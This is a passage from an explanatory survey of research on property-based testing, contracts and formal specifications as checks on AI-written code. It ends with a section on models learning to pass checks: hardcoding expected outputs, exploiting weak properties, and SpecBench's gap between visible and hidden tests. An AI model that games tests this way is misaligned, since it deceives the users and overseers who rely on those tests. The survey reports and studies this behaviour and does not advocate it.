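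To see which parts of the system mattered, He and colleagues added them one at a time for DeepSeek-R1-32B on LiveCodeBench:

| Version of the system | Tasks solved | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 64.4% | |
| Report the shortest failing input | 67.2% | +2.8 |
| Use AI-written properties | 68.5% | +1.3 |
| Discard properties that contradict the supplied examples | 71.6% | +3.1 |
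| Allow repeated revisions | 76.5% | +4.9 |

The AI-written properties helped much more once the system had checked them against a few trusted examples, so example tests were still essential for checking the properties. The starting point of 64.4% is hard to interpret because the table describes it as the rate with ordinary test feedback, but it is also the rate for programs that received no feedback. Some of the gain in the first step may therefore come from getting any feedback at all.

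A separate experiment tested how the content of the failure message affects repair. The researchers took programs that had failed an example test and described the same failure to the model in two ways, giving it one chance to repair the program. On the hard LiveCodeBench problems, the success rate was 28.1% before any repair. It rose to 32.0% when the message gave the expected and actual outputs, and to 36.2% when it gave the property the program had violated. Since both messages described the same failure, the extra 4.2 percentage points did not come from finding more faults.

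Properties also make wrong programs easier to notice. Without them, 25.3% of DeepSeek's programs on LiveCodeBench gave a wrong answer with no other sign of trouble. Inserting the properties as assertions reduced this to 12.6%, because about half of those programs now stopped with an error. The other half satisfied every property on the inputs tried. The share of programs that passed stayed at 64.4%, so the filtered properties raised few if any false alarms on correct programs.

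In another experiment, the researchers had the model repair programs that had initially failed. It repaired 17.4% of them with feedback from the visible example tests alone, about 34% with property feedback, and 40.8% with feedback from the hidden tests themselves. Each round with properties uses about 1.6 times as many tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) as a round of Self-Edit, but He and colleagues report that two rounds with properties beat five rounds of Self-Edit and use fewer tokens in total.

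### Does writing a contract first help?

A contract could also improve the code before it runs, by making a model spell out what the program should do. Gidey, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Better Specifications, Better Code*, using 1,007 competition problems and five open models. The contracts only guided the model that wrote the code and were never run as checks.

Each model wrote one program per problem under four conditions:

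- It wrote the code directly from the task.
- It first wrote a contract, then wrote the code from the task and the contract.
- A version of the model with extra training in writing contracts supplied the contract instead.
- That specially trained version also reviewed its contract and tried to repair any mistakes before handing it over.

| Model | No contract | Untrained contract | Trained contract | Trained, reviewed contract |
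|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 147 | 157 | 168 | 180 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 181 | 188 | 206 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 157 | 160 | 167 | 178 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 159 | 163 | 171 | 175 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 198 | 199 | 207 | 213 |

The table gives the number of problems solved out of 1,007. When simply asked for a contract, the models solved 1 to 10 more problems, an increase of 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. With the full method, they solved 15 to 33 more, or 1.5 to 3.3 points. All five models improved at every step, so the overall pattern is less likely to be due to chance alone. But the effects are small, and the smallest came from asking an ordinary model for a contract before it writes the code, which is what most users could do today.

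The totals also don't show that many results changed in each direction. Reviewing the contracts led DeepSeek-Coder to solve 32 problems it had failed before and to fail 20 it had solved, a net gain of 12. The other models had smaller net gains. None of the five gains from reviewing would be statistically significant on its own under McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results like these.

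A faulty contract can lead a model to write a faulty program. In one problem, the program had to compute a quantity for every contiguous part of a sequence and combine the results. The contract's English description was correct, but its formula computed the quantity only once, and the program repeated this mistake. The researchers judged every final contract by hand. Programs written from correct contracts passed 25–36% of the time, depending on the model, while those written from faulty ones passed at most 19%. Some of this difference must come from the difficulty of the problems, since correct contracts and correct programs are both easier to write for easy problems.

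Automatic review caught only some of the mistakes. When Qwen3.5-27B reviewed its own contracts, it flagged 507, but 211 of those needed no repair. It also accepted 185 contracts that needed repair. The researchers point out that because the same model wrote, reviewed and repaired the contracts, it could make the same mistake at each step.

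## How well do AI systems write properties?

In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), Vikram, Sunshine and colleagues had three AI models write property-based tests for 40 Python library functions. About 42% of the tests from the best model, GPT-4, ran without errors and passed. The models were given only the documentation and could not run their tests. Newer systems are agents that read the code, run their tests and correct them.

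### An agent that looks for bugs

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built one of these agents by writing a long prompt for Claude Code. The user names a Python module, file or function, and the agent goes through six steps:

1. It reads the code, the documentation and any other code that calls the target, to learn what the target promises and which inputs it expects.
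2. It proposes properties. The prompt allows only properties that the code or its documentation claims, not ones that the agent merely believes.
3. It writes a Hypothesis test for each of the most promising properties.
4. It runs the tests.
5. It triages the results. After a failure, it judges whether the code or the test is wrong, and revises the test if it was a false alarm. After a pass, it checks that the test was worth running.
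6. If it is convinced that it has found a bug, it writes a report with the failing test, a short script that reproduces the failure and sometimes a proposed fix.

The fifth step can correct a test that passes for the wrong reason. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe a test that passed only because the agent had wrapped all of it in code that suppresses errors. The agent noticed this, and without that code the test failed and exposed a bug.

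Some of the best finds came from very simple properties. A toolkit for Amazon's cloud service has a function that splits a dictionary into chunks, so joining the chunks should restore the dictionary. It didn't, because the function returned the first chunk every time. Another property was that random numbers from NumPy's Wald distribution are never negative, but a few were. The maintainers of both libraries accepted fixes, although the agent's fix for NumPy was wrong and the researchers had to replace it.

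The agent, using Claude Opus 4.1, worked through 933 modules from 100 Python packages and produced 984 reports. Two of the researchers independently judged 50 of the reports, then discussed their disagreements. They concluded that 56% described valid bugs and that 32% were also worth sending to the maintainers. With a sample this small, the share of valid reports could be from 42% to 70%.

The two reviewers often disagreed at first. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.31. If each had accepted 56% of the reports, that would mean they agreed on about two in three, compared with half by chance. Neither was an expert on all the libraries, so some of the final verdicts may be wrong too.

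The computing cost was $5.56 per report, or about $10 per valid bug if 56% of all the reports are valid. That estimate is slightly optimistic, because the researchers drew their sample from the 80% of reports that an AI model had scored highest. If the remaining 20% contained no valid bugs, the cost would be about $12 per valid bug. Human time probably costs much more, since expert review in a later phase of the project took an average of an hour per bug.

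Ranking the reports can save some of that time. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.1 score every report out of 15, and 18 of the 21 reports with full marks were valid. But a supervisor who read only those 21 would miss several hundred other valid bugs.

This design measures false alarms but not missed bugs. The agent reported nothing for 147 modules, and nobody knows whether they were free of bugs or the agent overlooked some. Measuring missed bugs requires code with known bugs, as in PBT-Bench.

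The agent also has trouble when the code's purpose is unclear. It tested whether a function called `easter()` always returns a Sunday, and the function returned other weekdays for some years in the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the calendars differ, but agreed it was confusing. Maaz and colleagues acknowledge that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is right.

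### Compilers, databases and other large programs

Python functions are easy to test because a test can call them directly. Naziri and colleagues tried the same agent, now with Claude Opus 5, on ten programs in five domains:

- the deep learning libraries JAX and PyTorch
- the databases PostgreSQL and ArangoDB
- the system programs OpenSSH (remote login) and cronie (job scheduling)
- the compilers GCC and Clang
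- vLLM and SGLang, which run language models for many users at once

Most of these take text in their own language, such as a database query or a C program. For the databases, system programs and compilers, the researchers supplied a little code that runs the program and returns its output, which took them about 30 minutes per domain. The agent wrote the properties, the input generators and the checks.

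In one test, the agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the scheduling rules in cronie's manual and compared it with the times that cronie listed. In the schedule `* * * * */2`, the last field selects every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, so the job should never run on a Monday. But for a period starting on a Sunday, cronie also listed midnight on Monday.

The researchers' 180 bug reports covered 742 features of the ten programs. Maintainers confirmed 65 new bugs and 44 that others had already reported. They rejected 3 reports and had not yet decided on the other 68. Of the 180 bugs, 24 were crashes, uncaught errors or hangs, and the rest were wrong results.

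The low rejection rate covers only bugs that survived filtering. Before reporting anything, the researchers had another AI agent discard false alarms, then read and reproduced each remaining bug themselves. In a separate run on 300 features, they examined a random sample of 30 distinct test failures and found that 9 were real (30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17–48%). A supervisor who used these tests without a filter would face about two false alarms for every real failure. The 30% isn't directly comparable with the 56% from the Python packages, which counted only failures that the agent chose to report.

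Tools built for one kind of program still find many crashes that the agent misses. In 12 hours, a compiler fuzzer called MetaMut found 23 crashes in GCC and Clang, while the agent's tests found 4, and the two sets did not overlap. MetaMut also covered more of the compilers' code, but it cannot check whether a compiled program gives the right answer. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the two, with the fuzzer supplying the inputs and the AI system supplying the properties.

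### Where the properties come from

In a sample of 500 tests, the agent drew 78% of the properties from documentation and 14% from code. For the two programs that run language models, it drew 38% from code. Properties drawn from code are riskier, because an agent that infers the intended behaviour from faulty code may treat the fault as intended.

About 41% of the tests compared two runs or two implementations. Tests of the deep learning libraries often compared a result with NumPy's. A test of cronie could check that `@weekly` and `0 0 * * 0`, which the manual describes as equivalent, produce the same schedule. Another 54% checked a condition on a single result. Round trips made up 3.5%, and 1.5% checked only that the program did not crash. These shares are approximate because AI models did most of the labelling, and two of them gave the same label for the source of a property only 75% of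 the time.

### Behaviour that is hard to observe

A clearly documented property can still be hard to test if the program's output doesn't show the relevant behaviour. For example, cronie's manual explains how to tell whether a line in a schedule file sets a variable or defines a job, but cronie's output doesn't show how it interpreted the line.

The agent found an indirect way to tell whether cronie reads a line as a variable setting or a job. Cronie accepts at most 1,000 settings, so the test writes a file with 1,000 settings and then adds the line. If cronie reports an error, it read the line as a setting; otherwise, it read the line as a job.

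This is clever but fragile, because it depends on a limit that has nothing to do with the property. If a later version raised the limit, the test would give false alarms. Naziri and colleagues suggest giving the agent more knowledge of the program or adding code that exposes the program's internal decisions, but tried neither. The second is easier for new code, since a supervisor can ask the AI system to include a function that returns how the program interpreted each line.

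Some tests hid failures by leaving out inputs, as in PBT-Bench. One PostgreSQL test discarded every query that the database rejected, so it could never catch the database rejecting a valid query. In another case, the agent reported a failure in a PyTorch function but then stopped generating the inputs that caused it, so the final test could not detect the bug described in the report.

### Full contracts from a description

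These agents choose which properties to test, so they can skip the difficult ones. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, instead asked 24 AI models for complete preconditions and postconditions. For each of 40 tasks adapted from HumanEval, they gave the models a description of the function and a few examples, but not its code. Every task needed a postcondition, and 19 also needed a precondition.

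For a function that returns the largest number in a list, for example, a full postcondition requires that the result is in the list and that no element is larger.

Each model tried each task ten times. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with the researchers' condition on every test, including tests with wrong outputs that it had to reject. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was correct 78% of the time, and the best open models 47%. All 24 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current models probably score higher.

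Preconditions were easier for the models than postconditions, mainly because they tend to be simpler. The hardest postconditions were those that need an explicit loop or recursion, such as a check that follows a run of repeated letters through a text. The ten tasks that the most models failed were all of this kind. Most models could handle conditions of the form "for every element of this list and every element of that one".

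One task, which no model solved, involves finding the text with the longest "stutter", a run of the same letter. The two models that came closest passed 93% of the tests but also counted repeated digits, such as "11", as stutters. Prasetya and colleagues note that a human programmer might make the same mistake.

Such mistakes are easy to miss. The researchers wrote tests by hand that ran every branch of the reference programs, then added automatically generated tests. The generated tests found mistakes in 32 (9.6%) of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet answers that had passed the handwritten tests.

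### Missing preconditions

AI models are fairly good at writing preconditions but tend to leave them out unless someone asks. Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, show why this causes false alarms. One task asks for the largest prime factor of n and says to assume that n is greater than 1 and not prime. Asked only for a postcondition, a model required the result to be a prime number that divides n. This fails for n = 1, which has no prime factors, even if the program is correct. (It is also too weak, because it doesn't require the largest factor.)

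The researchers gave GPT-5, GPT-4o and an open model 164 HumanEval tasks and asked for either a postcondition or a full contract. They used CrossHair, which analyses the paths through a Python function to find an input that violates an assertion. They counted a contract as sound if it ruled out all invalid inputs and a correct program never violated it, as far as CrossHair could determine within a minute.

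| GPT-5 was asked for | Passed ordinary tests on a correct program | Sound according to CrossHair |
|---|---|---|
| A postcondition | 87% | 13% |
| A full contract | 89% | 81% |

Ordinary tests hardly distinguish postconditions alone from full contracts, because the tests contain only valid inputs. Full contracts score higher on soundness partly by definition, since a postcondition alone cannot rule out invalid inputs. But when the researchers added the correct precondition to both, the models still did about 10 percentage points better when asked for a full contract.

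Full contracts also helped to find real bugs in 31 faulty functions, which the researchers took from solutions to introductory programming exercises. CrossHair found 14 of the bugs with GPT-5's full contracts, compared with 3 when it had only postconditions. One function converts 24-hour times into the angles of a clock's hands, and goes wrong from 12:00 onwards. With the full contract, CrossHair reported the failure at 12:00:00. With only the postcondition, it raised a false alarm by reporting a failure at −1 hours, −1 minutes and −1 seconds, which is not a real time.

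With a random testing tool, full contracts did not clearly expose more bugs than postconditions alone. GPT-5's full contracts exposed 8 bugs and its postconditions 6, while GPT-4o's exposed 7 and 9. The tool spent much of its time looking for inputs that satisfied the preconditions. However, the failures it found were more often real bugs when it used full contracts.

Many of the contracts were still too weak. The researchers also collected faulty programs that an early version of ChatGPT had written for each task. GPT-5 had ten attempts at each of the 164 tasks, but only 68 tasks got at least one sound contract with which CrossHair caught every faulty program.

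### Contracts as a plan for testing production code

Short exercises are weak evidence about large systems, where a function's behaviour may depend on databases, configuration or other services. *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (Tufano, McClure and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents, both running Gemini 3 Flash, using 90 bugs that had occurred in Google's own C++, Java, Python and Go software. One agent wrote tests directly. The other first wrote a plain-English contract for every function, listing its preconditions and postconditions, and then wrote tests for them.

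The researchers gave both agents the repaired code without its existing tests or any information about the bug. They then ran the agents' new tests on the faulty version. A bug counted as detected if the tests passed on the repaired version and at least one failed on the faulty version.

In a single run, the agent with contracts detected 41% of the bugs and the other agent 37%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over five runs, the figures were 63% and 53%, a statistically significant difference. The agent with contracts used 38% more tokens, enough for the other agent to make about two more runs. Those runs would probably not have closed the gap, since the other agent's fifth run raised its detection rate by only 1.6 percentage points.

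In 61% of runs, the contract named the condition that the bug violated, as judged by an AI model that had seen the repair. The agent detected the bug in 55% of those runs and in 19% of the runs where the contract omitted the condition. Part of this gap may be because bugs that are easy to describe are also easy to test for.

In 141 runs, the contract omitted the condition and the tests missed the bug. Tufano and colleagues sorted these omissions by type:

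| What the contract left out | Runs |
|---|---|
| A whole function | 35 |
| Handling of errors and special cases | 32 |
| How the code converts or calculates data | 27 |
| Exact constants or formats | 25 |
| Order of steps, boundaries and things that must not happen | 22 |

Even when the contract named the condition, the tests sometimes missed the bug, most often because the inputs were too simple or the agent never tested some of the contract's conditions.

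These results probably overstate how well the method would work on new AI-written code, because the agent derived its contracts from code that people had already repaired. Given the faulty version, it might have described the fault as intended behaviour, unless comments or other code revealed the mistake.

### Specifications for formal proof

Specifications for formal proofs must be exact, unlike contracts in English, and must be written in a much stricter language than Python. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models to specify all 164 HumanEval problems in the language of Rocq, a tool for writing proofs that a computer checks. They gave the models each problem's description and a correct Python solution.

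Rocq cannot run such a specification on a test case, so someone has to prove that it accepts the correct output. The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro Preview for this, since it was the best of the six models at writing these proofs. A specification passed if Gemini could prove that it accepts every correct output in a large set of tests and could not prove that it accepts any of ten wrong outputs.

| Author of the specifications | Valid Rocq code | Proved for the first test | Passed every check |
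|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78% | 61% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 46% | 15% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60% | 45% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 12% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 15% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| Human experts | – | 76% | 30% |

In the last row, specifications that experts had written and reviewed passed only 30% of the time, so most failures there probably came from the proofs. Each problem had about 750 tests, and one missing proof was enough to fail a good specification. Gemini's 28% is therefore a poor estimate of how many of its specifications were right.

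Among the specifications that were valid Rocq code, the proof for the first test succeeded for 100 of Gemini's 128 (78%), compared with 76% of the experts'. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, which may have written valid code mainly for easier problems. Still, Gemini had more trouble writing valid Rocq code than understanding the problem.

Yang and colleagues examined 156 specifications that were not valid code, all written by the three strongest models. In 45% of them, the model confused types, for instance by using a natural number where Rocq required an integer. Another 22% used a library without loading it. In 17%, the model wrote a recursive definition that made mathematical sense but that Rocq rejected because it could not confirm that the recursion always ends.

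Pass rates also varied with the kind of data. At least one model's specification passed for 35% of the problems about single numbers, 45% of those about text and 32% of those about lists of numbers. Problems about lists of texts or nested data, such as lists of lists, were the hardest, with at least one specification passing for only 4 of 16 (25%).

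## Who should write and control the properties?

A property-based test checks code against a property, and both can contain the same mistake. If an AI system misreads a task and writes both from that misreading, the test passes on every input.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a user who asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of integers. The user might want to keep one copy of each number, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4]. Or the user might want to remove every number that occurs more than once, which leaves [1, 3, 4]. AI models typically write the first version. If the same model also writes the test, the result could look like this:

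```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_remove_duplicates(numbers):
    result = remove_duplicates(numbers)
    assert len(set(result)) == len(result)
    assert set(result) == set(numbers)
```

`dict.fromkeys` keeps the first copy of each number. The first assertion requires the result to have no repeats, and the second requires it to contain the same numbers as the input. Both hold for every list, so no amount of random testing will reveal that the user wanted [1, 3, 4]. The other reading needs a different property:

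```python
assert all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)
```

This property requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input. It fails on [0, 0], because the function returns [0]. But nothing in the program shows which property is right. Only the user can decide that, as Lahiri points out.

Vague requests cause many of the bugs in AI-written code. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined 394 bugs in programs by DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. About 82% were visible in a plain-English description of what the program did, and 44–47% of those, or more than a third of all the bugs, arose because the request left something open. For example, a program might drop records that the user expected to keep, or return a default value instead of reporting an error.

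Whether a property can catch such a bug depends on who writes it.

| Who writes the properties | Errors they can catch | Errors they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Coding slips and the AI system's misreadings | Cases the person did not think of, and the person's own mistakes |
| The model that wrote the code | Coding slips, such as a lost element | Its own misreadings, and faults that it copies from the code into the property |
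| A different model | Coding slips, and misreadings that the two models do not share | Misreadings that both models share |
| A model drafts, a person approves | Coding slips, and misreadings that the person notices in the draft | Wrong or weak properties that look right, and properties missing from the draft |

### A person writes the properties

A person's main advantage is knowing what the program is for, not greater skill at writing tests. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) used four evaluation methods to compare tests written by people and by Claude, and found the AI-written tests no weaker, though it covered Python tests in general rather than properties in particular.

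People also differ a lot in how well they write checks. Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990), in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, asked 24 programmers to write runtime checks for existing versions of an aerospace program. Each programmer first designed checks from the specification alone, then added checks to one version after reading its code. Some programmers' checks were far better at detecting faults than others'. Some promising checks missed a fault because the programmer had put them in the wrong place. Many others raised false alarms, and adding the checks introduced new faults.

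The checks found faults that had been missed when the outputs of 28 versions were compared on a million random inputs. A check inside the program can examine intermediate values, not just the final result. Checks based on the specification were less effective alone than when combined with checks based on the code. So a person who writes properties without looking at the code will avoid copying its faults but miss some places where a check would be useful.

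Writing properties is slow even for people who like the method. In Goldstein and colleagues' interviews at Jane Street, 16 of 30 developers felt that writing specifications slowed them down. One thought the most common failure was "not knowing what properties to test". Another could tell at a glance whether the output for one example was acceptable, but found it very hard to turn that judgement into a general rule.

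The developers coped by choosing easy cases. The most common was comparison with a reference implementation, which 17 of the 30 had used. Those who reported their experience had a median of six years of property-based testing, so most people who supervise AI systems would probably find writing properties harder. Many may not be able to write one at all. Yuan and colleagues cite an estimate that 63% of people who create software by describing it to an AI system are not programmers.

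Someone who writes a property may also trust it too much. Eleven of the 30 developers admitted they did not think as hard as they should about whether their tests were effective. Three of them stopped improving a property once it caught a couple of bugs. Another developer's tests missed a bug in published code because the input generator never produced the case the developer had in mind.

### The model that wrote the code writes them

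Having the model write the properties for its own code takes the supervisor almost no effort and catches coding slips. For example, a model can write a sorting function that mishandles repeated elements but still correctly specify that the output must be a permutation of the input. Testing that property exposes the fault.

Properties written by a model are much less reliable when the model derives them from the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often faulty code misleads a model. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro descriptions of programming contest problems, along with C programs that people had submitted. The models wrote a formal specification for each program, and a tool then tried to prove that the program satisfied it. The models were not told which 500 programs were correct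 and which 903 were wrong. The proof should fail when a program is wrong and its specification matches the description.

Only about a quarter of the attempts on wrong programs produced a specification that matched the description and exposed the fault. Most of the others were not valid code, contained some other mistake, or were too complex to classify. In 185 of the 2,709 attempts, the tool proved a wrong program "correct". The specification described the program's faulty behaviour in 111 of these cases and was too weak to expose the fault in the other 74.

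How strongly a successful proof suggests that a program is correct depends on which model wrote the specification. With GPT-5.5's specifications, the tool accepted 25.2% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the wrong ones. If half of all programs were wrong, about 87% of accepted programs would be correct. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, it accepted 14.6% of the correct programs and 9.2% of the wrong ones, so only about 61% of accepted programs would be correct under the same assumption. Wang and colleagues had switched off the models' reasoning mode, and the models might do better with it on.

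One of the correct programs shows how a specification can become a copy of the code. The task is to count the cells in a diamond that starts as a single cell and grows at each step by every cell that shares a side with it. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote a postcondition that repeated this formula. The proof succeeded immediately, but it would have been just as easy if the formula had been wrong.

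When GPT-5.5 also saw the description, it specified the count step by step: the diamond has one cell at first, and step n adds 4(n − 1) cells. This is closer to the task, but the tool could not prove that it leads to the program's formula. A property-based test could check the same rule without a proof, by drawing random values of n from 2 upwards:

```python
assert cells(1) == 1
assert cells(n) - cells(n - 1) == 4 * (n - 1)
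```

People wrote the programs in this study, so the models could copy only the faults in the code. A model that checks its own code may also repeat its own misreading of the task. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote several different postconditions for one function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool. Dafny accepted the code with every one of them, although separate tests showed that some were wrong.

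### A different model writes them

A second model is less likely to make the same slip as the first, and if it never sees the code, the code can't mislead it. But it may still misread the task in the same way. Suppose the first model misreads 100 of 1,000 tasks. If the second independently misreads a tenth of all tasks, both will misread only about 10. But if half of the first model's misreadings come from requests that nearly every model misreads in the same way, both will misread more than 50. The request to remove duplicates is probably one of these.

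Holloway and colleagues compared properties written by different models and found no sign that models are more lenient with their own code. This doesn't settle the question, because the comparison would not reveal a misreading that all the models share. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of a program showed that separate teams of people don't fail independently either.

Keeping the code away from the second model is probably more important than choosing a different model. Wang and colleagues tried a weaker version of this, in which a single model first worked out the preconditions and postconditions from the description alone, then wrote the full specification with the code in view. The number of specifications that exposed the fault in a wrong program rose only from 676 to 680. Letting the models revise their specifications over several rounds raised it to 799, but GPT-5.5's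 total fell from 256 to 251. Wang and colleagues suggest that repeated revision can make a specification fit the faulty code more closely.

Formal proofs succeed much less often when the code is hidden. When the models had only the description and the function's signature (its name, inputs and output type), the tool proved 9% of the correct programs, half as many as when the models also had the code. Proofs usually need an invariant for each loop, and a model can't write one without the loop's code. A property-based test needs no loop invariants, so its author can usually work from the description and the signature.

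A second model is also useful when it interprets the request differently from the first. If one writes a property requiring the code to keep one copy of each number, and the other writes code that removes every number that appears more than once, the test fails and someone can ask the user which was meant. This works only if at least one model interprets the request as the user intended.

### A model drafts and a person approves

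The remaining option is for a model to write the properties and a person to check them. In the talk *Properties for the People*, Pierce proposes properties as the language in which people and AI agents agree on what a program should do. Pierce objects that the imprecision of ordinary English limits what people can express and makes it hard to improve a specification step by step. A property is precise, and a computer can run it. Pierce says AI tools can help write properties but should not write specifications "all by themselves".

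Lahiri similarly argues that because AI systems produce code faster than people can review it, people should review a statement of what the code should do and let a computer check the code against it. That statement could range from a few tests for the most ambiguous parts of the request to a full specification where reliability matters more.

For this to save work, properties have to be shorter than the code, and people have to notice when they are wrong.

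The first condition often holds. In the Jane Street interviews, 18 of 30 developers said properties were valuable in code review as a compact way to express what a program does. One dreaded reviewing "10,000 lines of tests" and found a property much shorter. Reviewers sometimes asked for properties when a change had none. Other developers found example tests easier to understand, because they show exactly what the program does with a given input.

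How much shorter a property is than the code it checks depends on the program. The two properties of sorting take two lines, however complicated the sorting method. But Polikarpova and colleagues' strong contracts for data structures were almost half as long as the code, and a business rule with many exceptions may need a property about as long as the function that implements it. The reviewer must also check that the input generator doesn't leave out important inputs.

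### Do reviewers notice wrong properties?

The best evidence on the second condition is discouraging. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, saw short functions, each with a description and an AI-written postcondition. They had to assume that the function was correct and decide whether the postcondition described it accurately.

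Participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was roughly 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 for both kinds, and they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Neither programming experience nor experience with assertions predicted who did better.

The largest gap was for a function that returns the sorted, unique elements that two lists have in common. This is the incorrect postcondition, where `ret` is the function's result:

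```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

`ret.count(value) == 1` only checks that the value occurs once in the result; it doesn't remove duplicates, though it looks as if it does. If `l1` is [1, 1, 2] and `l2` is [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1]. The list on the right contains both 1s from `l1`, so the assertion compares [1] with [1, 1] and fails. Only 10% of participants who saw this postcondition recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct one for the same function accepted it.

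At these rates, a reviewer is a weak filter. Suppose a model drafts 100 postconditions, 20 of them wrong. The reviewer would approve about 59 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The share of wrong postconditions would fall only from 20% to about 15%, and the reviewer would have rejected about 21 correct ones.

Most of the postconditions came with a plain-English comment describing them, but overall participants judged these postconditions no more accurately than the ones without a comment. Comments that left out part of the postcondition were worse than exact ones, and they made participants more confident than having no comment did. A supervisor who reads only the AI system's summary of a property could therefore feel reassured without good reason.

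Real reviews differ from this experiment. The postconditions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and half of those shown were wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to see, since Prasetya and colleagues found that the best models' incorrect answers were often nearly correct. A supervisor who requested the function also knows its purpose, whereas the participants had to learn it from a short description.

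The experiment also provides more evidence about properties that are too strong than about those that are too weak, because a postcondition counted as incorrect if it rejected at least one correct result. Running the code can reveal such a mistake even if the reviewer missed it, since a suitable input triggers a false alarm. A property that is too weak accepts incorrect results without raising any alarm.

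There is less evidence on whether people notice weak properties, but it isn't encouraging either. Kaufman and Murali asked participants how completely each postcondition described the function. For correct postconditions, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.18 with how well the postconditions caught planted bugs. Lahiri describes a specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong" for the same common-elements task. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and the result to have no duplicates. The experts missed that a function that always returns an empty list satisfies both conditions, a weakness that an automated check detected.

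### Making approval easier

Reviewers might judge assertions more accurately if the model wrote several short ones, each beside the sentence of the request that it comes from. In Kaufman and Murali's follow-up interviews, ten programmers thought aloud while judging five postconditions each. They did better when they could match each part of the postcondition with a part of the description, and they were wrong in 7 of the 12 cases in which they relied on intuition. In the main experiment, participants did better on simple type checks and equations than on conditions of the form "if A, then B". With assertions placed beside the request, reviewers could also see which sentences have none.

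Reviewers may also find it easier to judge examples than general rules. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, generates several candidate programs from a request and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It then asks the user whether a test on one of these inputs is right. For a request to find the common elements of two lists, one such test has [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] as inputs and [2, 2] as the expected output. If the user answers "no" because the result should not contain duplicates, TiCoder discards the candidates that keep them.

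In one study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 40% of AI-written programs without TiCoder and 84% with it. The study was small and used short benchmark tasks. TiCoder's questions can't reveal a misreading that all its candidate programs share, because they would all give the same output. To catch such a misreading, a supervisor could look at a few ordinary inputs and their outputs, even when no test fails. Anyone who wanted [1, 3, 4] would notice the mistake on seeing [1, 2, 3, 4].

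Yuan and colleagues go further and have people review a description of the code itself. Their system translates the program into structured English using mostly fixed rules, which helps keep details that a summary might lose. A model then compares this text with the request and highlights lines that may not match. The user can accept a suggested correction, keep the line or explain what they meant. Across two benchmarks and several models, the share of programs that passed the tests rose from 29–73% to 65–94%, which was better than with TiCoder.

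This approach can show the user a choice that nobody thought to write a property about, such as returning a default value after an error. However, the text gets longer as the program does, and a user who reads only the highlighted lines depends on the model to highlight the right ones. The approach also can't replace properties for complicated algorithms, because each line may look reasonable even when the result is wrong. Yuan and colleagues' system therefore also checks the program automatically against assertions that the user has reviewed in English.

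### When a model learns to pass the checks

Besides honest mistakes, a problem arises when a developer trains a model by rewarding it for code that passes tests, or lets an agent revise its code until the tests pass. Both processes favour code that passes, whether or not it does what the user wanted.

A program can pass example tests by storing the expected outputs instead of computing them, because those outputs are fixed. Property-based tests prevent this if they use new inputs on each run. But a program can still exploit a weak property. For example, a sorting function that always returns an empty list satisfies the property that the output is in order. A human programmer would hardly ever write that function, so the weak property might do little harm in human-written code. A process that tries many programs and keeps the ones that pass is more likely to find it.

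*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visible tests can overstate a program's quality. The researchers gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task came with a written specification and tests that the agent could run without limit. Afterwards, the researchers ran a second set of tests that the agent had never seen.

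The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden ones combine features. For a database, the visible tests check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might do both in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, so a program that fully meets the specification passes both sets.

Nearly every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests but much lower on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its attempts. Weaker models had larger gaps on average. Larger tasks also tended to have larger gaps, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap, and in some settings it grew.

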